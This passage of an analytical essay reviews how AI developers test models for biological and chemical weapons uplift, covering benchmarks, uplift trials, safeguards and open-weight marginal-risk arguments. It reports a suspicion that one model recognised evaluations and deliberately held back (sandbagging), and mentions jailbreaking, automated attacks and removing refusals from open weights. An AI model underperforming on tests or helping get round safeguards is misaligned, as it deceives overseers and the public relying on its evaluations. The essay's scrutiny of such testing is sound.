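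Anthropic explains in its announcement that a model needs the higher level of safeguards if it reaches the capability threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below that threshold. Under this rule, a company that knows nothing about a model's abilities must treat it as dangerous.

Anthropic wrote that it had not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 required ASL-3 protections. Ho and Berg quote its reason for adding them anyway: the model's knowledge and abilities in this area had kept improving, so "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Anthropic did rule out the need for protections beyond ASL-3.

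The announcement leaves some doubt about whether Anthropic had a choice. Anthropic described the decision as proactive and said that its policy lets it "err on the side of caution". But the rule as stated required the higher level if the company could not establish that Opus 4 was sufficiently far below the threshold. The difference matters because a company can more easily withdraw a voluntary precaution than a required one. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold.

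Anthropic had judged that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3 protections, but expected that a near-future model might. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company built the protections in anticipation of such a model. Having them ready made it easier to be cautious, since a developer without them would have had to delay its release. The decision is therefore weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thought it was that Opus 4 was dangerous.

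### The ten biology evaluations

Section 7.2 of Anthropic's *System card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) covers ten kinds of biology evaluation. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, and it includes the model's safety tests. The table groups these evaluations by what they involve.

| Type | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Question-and-answer tests | Virology problems with images, bioweapons knowledge, LAB-Bench, creative biology |
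| Tasks for the model | Long-form virology tasks, a task about evading suppliers' safety checks, short computational biology tasks |
| Work with people | Acquisition trial, expert red-teaming for ASL-3, expert red-teaming for ASL-4 |

In red-teaming, experts try to get dangerous help from the model. Question tests make up four of the ten if creative biology is counted as one. This matches Ho and Berg's estimate of around 40% for Anthropic.

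The acquisition trial comes closest to measuring uplift. It compared how well people planned the acquisition of a biological weapon with the model's help and with the internet alone. The internet-only score was 25%, and Anthropic defined uplift as a ratio:

uplift = score with the model / score with the internet alone

Anthropic set the threshold for "significant additional risk" at an uplift of 5. Ho and Berg point out that five times the 25% baseline is 125%. If a plan could not score above 100%, the largest possible uplift was 4, so no model could have reached the threshold. If scores could exceed 100%, the threshold makes sense, but Anthropic published neither the range of scores nor the marking scheme.

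A ratio also depends heavily on the control group. Suppose people with a model score 75%. Their uplift is 3 if the control group, using only the internet, scores 25%, but 3.75 if it scores 20% and 2.5 if it scores 30%. Some of this variation is appropriate, because a model adds less when people already do well without it. But in a trial with few participants, the control score can easily be off by five points, and dividing by it magnifies the error. A published result should therefore include both scores and their uncertainty along with the ratio.

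The trial was based on text, so it could not test manual skills or whether anyone could obtain the materials. Ho and Berg quote Anthropic's statement in the system card that it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift". The company relied on a probabilistic model to make that translation and had funded longer studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skills. Even its trial with people therefore needed the same kind of added assumptions as a multiple-choice score, though fewer of them.

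### What the safeguards were meant to prevent

Anthropic intended the ASL-3 protections to prevent extended help through the whole process of making a weapon, where that help would let people do more than they already could without language models. This aim was narrower than keeping hazardous knowledge from users, and Anthropic did not try to block single pieces of commonly available information.

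Anthropic added classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and responses in real time and block a narrow range of harmful content. It also offered rewards for finding jailbreaks, monitored use for signs of them, and planned to train new classifiers on the ones it found. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights. One limited how fast data could leave the company's systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy the weights, which are a large file.

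Knowledge benchmarks mostly test single facts, which these safeguards do not block. The safeguards could therefore make Claude Opus 4 much less useful to an attacker without lowering its score on a test such as WMDP. Such a score may help a company decide whether to add safeguards like these, but it is a poor measure of whether they work.

The classifiers needed extra computing power, which Anthropic described as moderate, and they sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Biology researchers are probably the most likely to be affected by these errors.

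### OpenAI's "High" rating

In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI executives expected coming models to reach the company's high-risk category for biology. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "High" capability in this field as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm.

The following month, OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent this rating and activated the associated safeguards, although it wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model had the capability. When it released GPT-5, OpenAI described the reasoning version in almost the same words, cited ChatGPT agent as the precedent and called its approach precautionary.

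This statement is less informative than Anthropic's. A company could truthfully say that it lacked definitive evidence whether it thought the danger was 90% likely or 1% likely. Anthropic at least said that it could no longer make the case for safety. Neither company published a probability, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two were equally worried or equally cautious.

Unlike a chatbot that answers from memory, ChatGPT agent could also operate a web browser, run code in a terminal with limited network access, and read a user's connected files and applications. The open-book experiment in *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a closed-book test of the underlying model would have left out much of what made the agent useful.

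### Epoch AI's review of eight developers

Three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, Ho and Berg concluded that such tests did not give strong evidence that language models could help amateurs make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic's decision was largely justified.

They found that the share of evaluations using automatically marked questions ranged from around 40% at Anthropic to 80% at Google DeepMind. These figures count evaluations, so they don't show how much weight each one carried in a decision. A company could run eight question tests and base its decision on a single trial with people.

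Companies differed even more in how much they tested. Anthropic reported ten biology evaluations for Claude Opus 4, while OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini, in a section shorter than those in the system cards for some of its earlier models. Ho and Berg found Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's on Llama 4 less comprehensive than either. As far as they knew, the other four developers, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had not released any information about whether they had tested for biological risk.

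Ho and Berg's data also show that models quickly saturated the public benchmarks. In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts. By June 2025, the leading models clearly exceeded the experts and were approaching perfect scores on most of the tests, including tests of practical laboratory knowledge as well as textbook questions. Of the three benchmarks companies used most often, WMDP and LAB-Bench were largely saturated, but the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) was not.

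Ho and Berg could not tell whether the models could now help amateurs make a weapon or whether the tests had left out what makes one difficult to make. The high scores therefore took away one reason to think the models were safe, but did not show that they were dangerous.

The other evaluations might have resolved this, but companies published too little about them. Besides the missing details of the acquisition trial, system cards often omitted how hard the testers had tried to get the model's best performance and who had done the red-teaming. Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy is necessary, and that the right amount depends on whether a test is meant to inform scientists, company managers or policymakers. They conclude that readers mostly had to take companies at their word, even those that published the most.

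Comparing models from different companies was also hard because developers usually run their private tests only on their own models. Outsiders could not tell how o4-mini, which Ho and Berg considered about as capable as Claude Opus 4, would have done in Anthropic's acquisition trial. Public benchmarks allow such comparisons, but by then most no longer showed differences between models.

### How weak evidence can justify a precaution

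It may seem inconsistent to call the evidence weak and the safeguards justified. The two judgements fit together because a precaution requires much less certainty than a finding of danger. The earlier comparison of harm and cost assumed safeguards that fully prevent the harm. Safeguards that prevent only part of it are worth adding when

*p* × *e* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the model has the dangerous capability, *e* is the share of the resulting harm that the safeguards would prevent, *H* is the harm the capability would be expected to cause, and *C* is the cost of the safeguards.

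A company could reasonably add safeguards even if it believed that its model was probably harmless. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the harm would be 200 times the cost of the safeguards and that the safeguards would prevent half of it. They would then be worth adding if the probability that the model is dangerous were above 1%. If they would prevent only a tenth of the harm, the probability would have to be above 5%.

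The formula also shows how sceptics can challenge the decision. Ho and Berg discuss two of their objections, that knowledge tests miss hand skills and that an attacker needs a well-equipped laboratory. Both mainly lower *H*, the harm expected from a model that gives good advice. If the need for hand skills and a laboratory stopped nine in ten of the attacks the model would otherwise make possible, *H* would fall from 200 to 20 times the cost of the safeguards. Safeguards that prevented half the harm would then be justified only if the probability that the model gives good advice were above 10%.

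Ho and Berg think both objections are valid but not strong enough to rule out the danger. Many people already have access to a suitable laboratory, and some routes to a weapon may not need one. The written tests also cover a decent part of the work before and around the laboratory stage. Physical tests would answer the sceptics better, but they are expensive and hard to repeat for each model, so a company that relied on them would often have to release its model before it had the results.

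This reasoning has a problem too, because almost any risk is hard to rule out. If saturated tests can never clear a model, every later model will also need the safeguards, and a rating given to every model can't distinguish between them. Whether the precaution is justified depends on its burden. Applying moderately burdensome safeguards to all leading models may be sensible, but the same argument would not support halting all work on them unless *p*, *e* or *H* were much larger.

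### The case that the concern had outrun the evidence

Peppin and colleagues had examined the same question before Claude Opus 4 appeared and were much more sceptical, writing that the available scientific evidence did not support popular concerns about AI and biological risk. Several of them worked at Cohere, which does not track this risk, but their argument rests on published studies.

They found only four studies of whether language models helped people plan an attack. Two were the student exercise and the RAND trial. The third was an OpenAI trial with 50 people who had biology doctorates and 50 undergraduates, which found no statistically significant uplift. The fourth was an Anthropic trial of Claude 3. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" but did not give the number of participants or make clear whether the result was statistically significant. The contractor Gryphon Scientific was involved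 in all three studies that compared a model with the internet, so a flaw in its approach could have affected all three.

Peppin and colleagues also wanted researchers to study every stage of an attack, including access to materials and laboratories, and to test how better information at one stage changes the chance of success at the next. They knew of no study that had done this. They recommended paying more attention to AI built specifically for biology, instead of treating every general-purpose model as a possible threat.

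Their criticism of the research was fair, and it also applies to much of the evidence on Claude Opus 4. Their inference that the models posed no immediate risk is less secure, because small trials often miss real effects, even substantial ones. Suppose 50 people use a model and 50 use only the internet, and 25% of the internet group succeed. If the model raised the success rate to 40%, the difference would be statistically significant only about 36% of the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the model would have to raise the rate to about 52%.

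A trial's average result can also hide the few people whom a model would enable to do harm. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and access to materials needed. If a model enabled another 30,000, it would double that number, but the newcomers would be only about four in every million people. No trial with 100 participants could detect such a change. This is a reason to doubt reassuring trials, but it doesn't show that any model has had this effect.

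Peppin and colleagues disagree with Ho and Berg partly about who bears the burden of proof. Peppin and colleagues warned policymakers against basing rules on tests that lack validity. Ho and Berg asked whether one company should add safeguards to one model while its tests were inconclusive. A person could accept both positions, because a law that binds every developer costs more and is harder to reverse than a company's temporary precaution.

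### Outside testing as an answer to secrecy

Ho and Berg suggested placing more trust in evaluations by outside organisations, which have less reason to underreport a danger. But they noted that these organisations often could not test the newest models before release, and that companies could run their own tests more easily.

The assessment in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) overcame some of these problems. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to the model on 26 October 2026, received SecureBio's first findings four days later and its final report on 13 November, and released the model on 17 November. SecureBio decided how to run the tests, published its methods and limitations, and compared its work with AEF-1, a standard for transparent independent assessments.

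Such reporting is useful because small details of a test can change its result. In October 2026, OpenAI corrected the World Class Biology score of an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, from 61.6% to 59.2%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). SecureBio's original run had allowed web search, while the comparison models had worked without it. A reader who saw only the percentages could not have found this mistake.

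A reporting standard makes testing errors easier to find. It helps less with Ho and Berg's main concern, because a company can report every setting of a benchmark and still not know how the score relates to danger.

### Anthropic's 2026 system cards

In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a new version of its policy that puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on assessing overall risk, according to *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, a summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card. Anthropic now also publishes regular risk reports that cover all its models together.

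Anthropic still makes decisions about particular levels of capability. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, it treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern making known chemical or biological weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities, which concern new ones. It released the model with the same expanded biological safeguards as the earlier Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1.

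Anthropic argued that Opus 5.5 fell short of CB-2 by comparing it with Claude Mythos 5.1, an earlier model it had already judged to be below that level, rather than by relying on a low benchmark score. It found only modest differences between the two across its evaluations. Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and Anthropic thought these weaknesses limited how far the model could replace scarce human experts.

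This reasoning relies on observed failures instead of a score, and it can be strong if the failures are in abilities an attacker would need. But any mistake in the judgement of Mythos 5.1 carries over to it. It also depends on users being unable to work around the weaknesses, for instance by having a human expert do the parts the model does badly.

The risk a model poses depends on access as well as capability. The *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) covers a single model that Anthropic released in two forms. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. An assessment of the model's knowledge therefore applies to both forms, but what an ordinary user can get from it has to be assessed separately for each.

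### Question tests and OpenAI's ratings

OpenAI still gives question tests considerable weight at the High level. The clearest example is GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development that OpenAI offers only to approved organisations. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists biology evaluations that include questions about laboratory protocols, troubleshooting, hazardous knowledge and virology, along with several predictive tasks.

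Infobae reports that the model crossed OpenAI's indicative thresholds for High capability on three of four evaluations, and that OpenAI therefore kept the High rating. OpenAI also cautioned that the tests measure specific abilities and do not fully assess the model's ability to cause biological harm.

One of the tests, on hazardous knowledge, shows how much refusals can affect a score. GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model at the time, so the two have the same underlying knowledge. OpenAI changed only which requests GPT-Rosalind-6 would answer and who could use it, but the two models' scores differed by 15 points.

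| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Rosalind-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions refused | 29.2% | 9.4% |
| Score with refusals counted as wrong | 63.3% | 78.3% |
| Approximate score on the questions it answered | 89% | 86% |

The last row divides each score by the share of questions the model did not refuse. This is approximate because OpenAI based the scores on the most common answer in 32 attempts, and a model may refuse a question on some attempts but not others. Still, the difference between the two nearly disappears, as it should for identical weights.

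OpenAI's threshold for this test is 80%, and GPT-Rosalind-6 falls just below it if refusals count as wrong. To estimate what safety training might be hiding, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct, which is 85.0%. The model's actual knowledge should lie between the two scores. It would reach the threshold if it could answer about a quarter of the questions it refused, so the result depends little on OpenAI's cautious assumption that it could answer all of them.

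The adjustment gives more credit to a version that refuses more questions, so GPT-6 Astra would probably score around 90%, above GPT-Rosalind-6. Giving too much credit is the safer error when trying to rule out a danger, because a company cannot make a knowledgeable model look ignorant by training it to refuse. However, using the adjusted scores to rank models by knowledge would be a mistake.

### GPT-6.2 and the next level up

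OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) separates the evaluations for High biological capability from those for Critical, the level above. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra and the accompanying GPT-6.2 Sol as High.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that scores on the High tests fell slightly from GPT-6 Astra and that the Critical tests showed small net progress. The fall did not affect the High rating. Once a company treats its models as High and expects to keep doing so, a few points on these tests don't change what it does. The Critical tests matter more because OpenAI has said it is beginning to prepare for models that reach that level.

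SecureBio's results were also mixed. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on VCT, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra and well above GPT-5.5's score in April. It did slightly better on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test but worse on SecureBio's tests of routine laboratory methods and very advanced biology. It also scored about 61% on the updated VCT, which SecureBio designed to be more resistant to shortcuts. That is evidence that clues in the original questions had not greatly inflated its score, unless the updated questions are easier in other ways.

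SecureBio leaves refused questions out of these scores, so they measure what the model knows better than how much it would help a user. SecureBio considered its most important finding to be a safeguard problem that question scores alone would not have revealed. When OpenAI had switched off the separate biological classifiers, one early version rarely refused a hazardous task that earlier models had refused every time. OpenAI then supplied a version that always refused.

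Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised the tests and held back. OpenAI did find more signs that this model knew when it was being tested than it had found in GPT-6 Astra. But one would also expect small rises and falls in scores between two models of similar ability. Mowshowitz also reports that another outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements, which are harder to explain if the model was holding back on biology in general. The suspicion matters mainly for the Critical tests, where a falsely low score could keep OpenAI from adding stronger safeguards.

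OpenAI has added evaluations that resemble research more closely than an exam does. Turner (2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. In Bio-Probe, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model could not have memorised them. But with so few results, a model that predicted 70% of them correctly could have a true success rate anywhere from about 50% to 90%. EUREKA-Bench tests whether a model can develop new computational methods in biology, and scores each method's accuracy and novelty separately.

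Sequitur's evaluation had GPT-6.2 Astra run a simulated laboratory project that would take several weeks in reality. The model had to design the experiments, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret data without further guidance. The organisms were harmless, and the simulation assumed an advanced, well-funded laboratory, which many attackers would lack.

OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to test a version of the model without safeguards. The experts used short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialised knowledge might when looking for ideas, and judged the model weak at coming up with new biological threats. Because this tested unskilled use, it gives less reassurance about people who could guide the model with detailed questions.

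The experts' judgement and Sequitur's large improvements need not conflict, since a model can carry out a project well and still have poor ideas for one. Combining such results into a rating is harder than comparing a score with a threshold. OpenAI has an indicative threshold for its hazardous knowledge questions, but does not yet have one for how much uplift in Sequitur's laboratory simulation would be concerning.

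## Nova Premier, Code World Model and Beam: releases judged to be within limits

Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their safeguards because their tests could not rule out dangerous abilities in a model. Amazon, Meta and Reflection AI used similar tests to justify releasing their models. That argument needs stronger evidence, because its conclusion could be wrong if the tests missed a single dangerous ability.

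Amazon hosts Nova Premier itself, so it can still change the filters after release. Meta and Reflection published the weights of Code World Model and Beam, and they cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. Amazon compared its model mainly with its own previous one, while Meta and Reflection compared theirs with a range of open models.

### Nova Premier's gains and sampling error

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) reports results from four automatically marked tests of biology and chemistry. Nova Premier outscored its predecessor, Nova Pro, on all four. The last column shows the range of true gains consistent with the results, assuming the two models' scores are independent.

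| Test | Questions | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Gain in points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 1,273 | 82% | 84% | 2 | −1 to 5 |
| WMDP chemistry | 408 | 63% | 66% | 3 | −4 to 10 |
| LAB-Bench protocol questions | 108 | 34% | 48% | 14 | 1 to 27 |
| BioLP-bench | 800 | 10% | 23% | 13 | 9 to 17 |

Krishna and colleagues call the WMDP gains "modest but reliable". Whether they are reliable depends on sampling error, the amount by which a score would vary if the writers had happened to choose other questions of the same kind. For a score *p* on *n* questions, the standard error is

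standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

This gives a standard error of about 1.0 point for Nova Premier's biology score and 2.3 points for its chemistry score. Meta's ranges for Code World Model provide a check, since Meta calculated them differently, by repeatedly resampling questions and answers. They extend 2.3 points either way in biology and 4.5 in chemistry. A 95% range extends roughly two standard errors either way, so these correspond to standard errors of about 1.2 and 2.3.

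Nova Pro's scores are uncertain too, which adds to the uncertainty in the gains. The standard error of the gain is about 1.5 points in biology and 3.3 in chemistry, so neither gain reaches the usual threshold of about two standard errors. The published figures therefore don't support the word "reliable".

A paired comparison could be more precise, because both models answered the same questions. It uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The biology gain would be statistically significant if these made up less than about 13% of the set, and the chemistry gain if they made up less than about 10%. The models would differ on about 28% of the biology questions and 46% of the chemistry questions if their mistakes were unrelated. Models from the same company probably agree more often than that, so the biology gain may well be real. The chemistry gain would need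 much closer agreement to be significant. Krishna and colleagues do not publish the counts needed for this comparison.

For a release decision, however, the important figure is the largest improvement compatible with the WMDP results, which is five points in biology and ten in chemistry. Amazon had to show that Nova Premier was not too capable, and a gain too small to be statistically significant is not evidence of that.

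The gains on the protocol tests are larger, and they matter more because these tests are closer to practical laboratory problems. However, the 800 BioLP-bench questions cover only 11 protocols, so a model that handles one protocol well may get many related questions right, and the true uncertainty is probably wider than the table shows. Krishna and colleagues write that the LAB-Bench gain cut errors in the order of steps by about a third, but wrong answers overall fell by about a fifth, from 66% to 52%.

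Nova Premier's scores were well below the expert scores in METR's template for developers behind the frontier, but its 23% on BioLP-bench was above GPT-4o's 20%. Under that template, Amazon could not have cleared the model with easy-to-run benchmarks and would have had to run deeper tests.

Krishna and colleagues do not say what score on any of the four tests would have been too high. They describe the WMDP results as typical of leading models, which they say generally score between 40% and 90%, depending on the subject and difficulty. Almost any capable model would score within that range, so doing so is not evidence that a model is safe.

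### Expert ratings of Nova Premier's answers

Amazon also asked Nemesys Insights to examine the model's free-form answers. Nemesys chose 120 biology prompts, leaving out any question that appeared word for word in WMDP. Three specialists scored each response blind.

Nova Premier refused 17% of the prompts, partly deflected another 18% and answered the other 78 prompts directly. The specialists thought a model should definitely have refused 44 of those 78. They rated the direct answers, on average, 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded from this "limited exploratory analysis" that the model routinely showed a capability that was necessary but not sufficient to cross Amazon's threshold for biological weapons.

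A model crosses that threshold if its expert-level, interactive instruction gives a non-expert material uplift over public tools and lets that person reliably produce and use a weapon. Nemesys rated the quality of the instruction. Krishna and colleagues mention uplift studies as part of their method, but the only human evaluation they report for these weapons is the specialists' rating of answers. In that evaluation, nobody tried to carry out a plan with the model's help, and no comparison group used only the internet.

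Krishna and colleagues nevertheless found Nova Premier safe for public release. Their evidence supports only the weaker claim that no test had shown the model exceeded the threshold. Under the rule Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4, that would not have been enough to avoid stronger protections. Much of the difference between the two decisions comes from how each company handled incomplete evidence.

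Krishna and colleagues promised more rigorous studies for later models. In a later study of attack plans, researchers from Amazon and Nemesys did compare people with and without a model.

### Code World Model against three open models

To judge how much a new open model would add to what people could already download, Meta compared Code World Model with Llama 4 Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The table uses figures from the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* to compare the model with whichever of those three did best on each test. The number after each score is the 95% margin of error.

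| Test | Code World Model | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 78.1% ± 2.3 | 86.4% ± 1.8 (Llama 4 Maverick) |
| WMDP chemistry | 64.6% ± 4.5 | 76.5% ± 4.2 (Llama 4 Maverick) |
| BioLP-bench | 17.7% ± 2.7 | 25.0% ± 3.1 (gpt-oss-120b) |
| Meta's protocol questions | 43.6% ± 4.7 | 51.0% ± 4.7 (Qwen3-Coder) |
| Meta's knowledge questions, one answer | 69.5% ± 5.5 | 76.5% ± 5.3 (gpt-oss-120b) |
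| Meta's knowledge questions, several answers | 28.7% ± 7.5 | 42.2% ± 8.8 (gpt-oss-120b) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 32.7% ± 5.8 | 47.4% ± 6.2 (gpt-oss-120b) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31.2% ± 7.8 | 48.1% ± 8.8 (gpt-oss-120b) |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 23.8% ± 6.2 | 40.7% ± 8.3 (gpt-oss-120b) |

Meta wrote the protocol and knowledge questions with outside experts, who used low-risk organisms as stand-ins for dangerous ones. These questions test knowledge more closely tied to a threat than WMDP's questions do, but Meta keeps them private.

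Code World Model scored below the best comparison model on all nine tests, and sampling error is unlikely to explain eight of the nine gaps. It clearly beat one comparison model, Qwen3-Coder, on BioLP-bench, but the best model is the right comparison because an attacker who can download any of them would presumably choose the most useful. All three comparison models date from 2025, and Meta published its assessment in May 2026, so the newest open models by then would probably have set an even higher standard.

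Meta concluded that the release was unlikely to increase the risk of catastrophe and placed the model within the "moderate" level of its safety framework. Of the three companies' biological comparisons, this one supports its conclusion best, because the new model was measurably weaker. The conclusion still depends on the tests covering the abilities that matter, and Meta acknowledges that they leave some out. The tests also don't measure how easy a model is to run. Code World Model needs much less memory than Qwen3-Coder because it has 32 billion parameters rather than 480 billion.

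### Beam's biological evidence

Reflection rated Beam "Limited" for biological weapons. Under the framework it used, this means the model does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open models. A dangerous model could therefore receive the same rating if others like it were already available.

Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (October 2026) reported that Reflection would publish its safety results together with the weights. Outside readers therefore could not examine the case for releasing the model until the release could no longer be reversed, although Reflection commissioned some outside testing beforehand.

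The rating draws on knowledge tests, tasks with biological software, refusals and a trial with people. Reflection ran the automated tests on Beam and 12 other open models.

| Test | Beam | Beam's rank among 13 | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.5% | 8th | 59.3% |
| World Class Biology | 37.9% | 8th | 47.9% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 52% | joint 3rd | 56.4% |
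| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 61% | 1st | 60.7% |
| DNA design task | 82.1% | 11th | 100% |
| Task about evading suppliers' safety checks | 27.9% | 11th | 46.2% |
| High-risk requests refused | 64.6% | 2nd | 77.1% |

Beam came first on the Human Pathogen test, but the top five models were within one point of each other on 100 questions, and the standard error of each score could be almost five points, so the ranking does not show that Beam knows more than the others. The result places Beam among the most knowledgeable open models in the area the test's designers considered most prone to misuse. The scores are consistent with Reflection's claim that Beam falls within the existing field, but they give no reason to think that Beam knows little.

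Beam did worse on the two software tasks. Each used only ten DNA sequences, so one sequence could change the result considerably. Performance also varied between attempts. When Reflection counted only the best of three attempts at each sequence, Beam's average on the second task rose from 27.9% to 51.6%, and its rank from 11th to fifth. An attacker can try several times too, but would need to recognise the best attempt to benefit from it.

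The refusal rate is weak evidence about risk once the weights are public, as FAR.AI's experiments with the Llama 3 models showed. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, in which the AI company describes how it released its own open models, also warns against treating refusals as a lasting safeguard.

In the human trial, 20 people without a science background had five hours to plan laboratory work with a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open model. A specialist scored the plans against a list of 14 elements, but nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

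Reflection acknowledged that the result was not statistically significant, but concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't establish this, because everyone had a model and there was no internet-only group for comparison. The many zeros suggest that neither model makes the task easy, but ten people are too few to rule out that a model helps a substantial minority. If 26% of such novices could write a strong plan with Beam, there would be about a 5% chance that none in a group of ten would do so. The one high score with Kimi K3 shows how much the results can depend on a single participant.

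The biological evidence therefore supports the claim that Beam is roughly similar to other open models. This evidence is broader than Amazon's or Meta's, and the test results differ enough that a single score would have been misleading. Reflection also considered real-world obstacles, such as access to materials, when it set its rating.

### The chemical findings

Beam has the same "Limited" rating for chemical weapons, based on much less evidence. Reflection reports only one test of its chemical knowledge, WMDP's chemistry set, on which Beam scored 62.4%. The 13 models scored between 58.6% and 78.2%. Corrected for blind guessing, Beam's score corresponds to knowing about half the answers, and the best model's score to knowing about 71%.

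Besides WMDP, Reflection cites outside testing and real-world obstacles to misuse in support of the rating. In the outside testing, the security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker that made up to 200 attempts per scenario to extract harmful chemical information. Few attempts succeeded, and fewer than half of the scenarios produced any success. In Reflection's own tests, Beam refused or redirected 86.2% of harmful requests about chemical weapons. But this evidence mainly concerns whether Beam will help, and someone with the weights can change that. No software task or human trial in chemistry accompanies the knowledge score.

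Reflection warns that score differences on a forced-choice test do not directly establish differences in how well models could help with chemical misuse in practice, and that higher accuracy "does not, by itself, demonstrate operational chemical-weapons capability". The same limits apply to a lower score, which does not show that a model would be useless in practice.

Reflection goes further and states that Beam's chemical knowledge remains at the level of general, publicly available science. WMDP scores cannot support this, because the benchmark's makers removed the most sensitive material, so a model with that knowledge could get the same score as one without it.

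The way Reflection ran the chemistry test may also have lowered Beam's score. It recorded the letter from A to D to which the model gave the highest probability, without letting it reason first. In the biology tests, Beam could use its highest reasoning setting and write at length. Meta let Code World Model write long answers before choosing, and that much smaller model scored 64.6% in chemistry, slightly above Beam. Beam led it by 16 to 30 points on three biology tests, although two of those tests had changed between the evaluations. Beam may be weaker at chemistry, but a second run with reasoning would show how much of the result comes from the method. The other 12 models also had to answer without reasoning, which makes the ranking fairer, but this may not have lowered every model's score equally.

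Amazon and Meta also relied on WMDP as their only dedicated chemistry test, so all three developers used the same public question set to support their conclusions about chemical weapons.

### How the marginal-risk argument works

Meta and Reflection both argue from marginal risk. If *R* stands for the total risk from a set of available models, then

marginal risk = *R*(existing models and the new one) − *R*(existing models)

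If people can already download a model that is at least as useful for every step of an attack, releasing another one helps attackers little. Keeping the new model private would not remove the existing danger, and researchers and ordinary users would lose its benefits. This is a strong argument for releasing the model when a single developer is deciding on a single release.

This reasoning depends on the new model being no better in any way that matters to an attacker. Models with similar test scores can still differ in cost, size or ease of use. Thinking Machines accepts that not advancing the frontier of dangerous capability is "important but not sufficient". When it released its open model Inkling, it also considered whether the model's ability to handle images and sound, its accessibility or its ease of customisation could make harmful capabilities easier to use.

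The argument also says nothing about whether the existing risk is acceptable. Each released model joins the set against which developers judge the next one. Over a series of releases,

total increase in risk = marginal risk 1 + marginal risk 2 + … + marginal risk *n*

Small increases can add up over several releases. If each of ten releases scores three points above the best earlier model, the best available score rises by 30 points. On a 100-question test, two models with scores near 50% must differ by about 14 points for the difference to be statistically significant, unless the tester uses a paired comparison. A developer could therefore report "no significant difference" for each release.

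Parts of such a chain already exist. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3. A version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had trained to be as dangerous as possible scored about three to five points above DeepSeek R1 with web browsing on SecureBio's tests. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. Meta then used gpt-oss as a comparison model for Code World Model, and gpt-oss had the highest score on six of the nine tests in the table. Reflection later compared Beam with both gpt-oss and Inkling, which Thinking Machines had cleared by comparing it with earlier open models. Reflection is training a larger model, for which Beam could serve as a baseline.

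The baseline has risen quickly. On the Human Pathogen test, Meta's best comparison model scored 48.1%, while the weakest of Reflection's 13 scored 48.3%. The two companies may have used different versions of that test, so these scores are only roughly comparable. On the Molecular Biology test, the best comparison score rose from 47.4% to 59.3%. A model could therefore know much more in late 2026 than before and still count as adding little risk. Marginal-risk arguments may not have caused the rise. Code World Model did not contribute to it, and other developers may have released stronger models without making such arguments.

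A developer can guard against this by also comparing its model with a fixed reference. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with its own o3, which it had judged to be below its High threshold for biology. That reference stays the same when other companies release new models. It is only as good as OpenAI's judgement of o3, but that judgement is a definite claim that critics can examine. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a proposal for releasing open models in tiers, similarly argues that developers should base decisions about openness on demonstrated safety and the context of the risk, not on precedent.

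### Testing a model at its best

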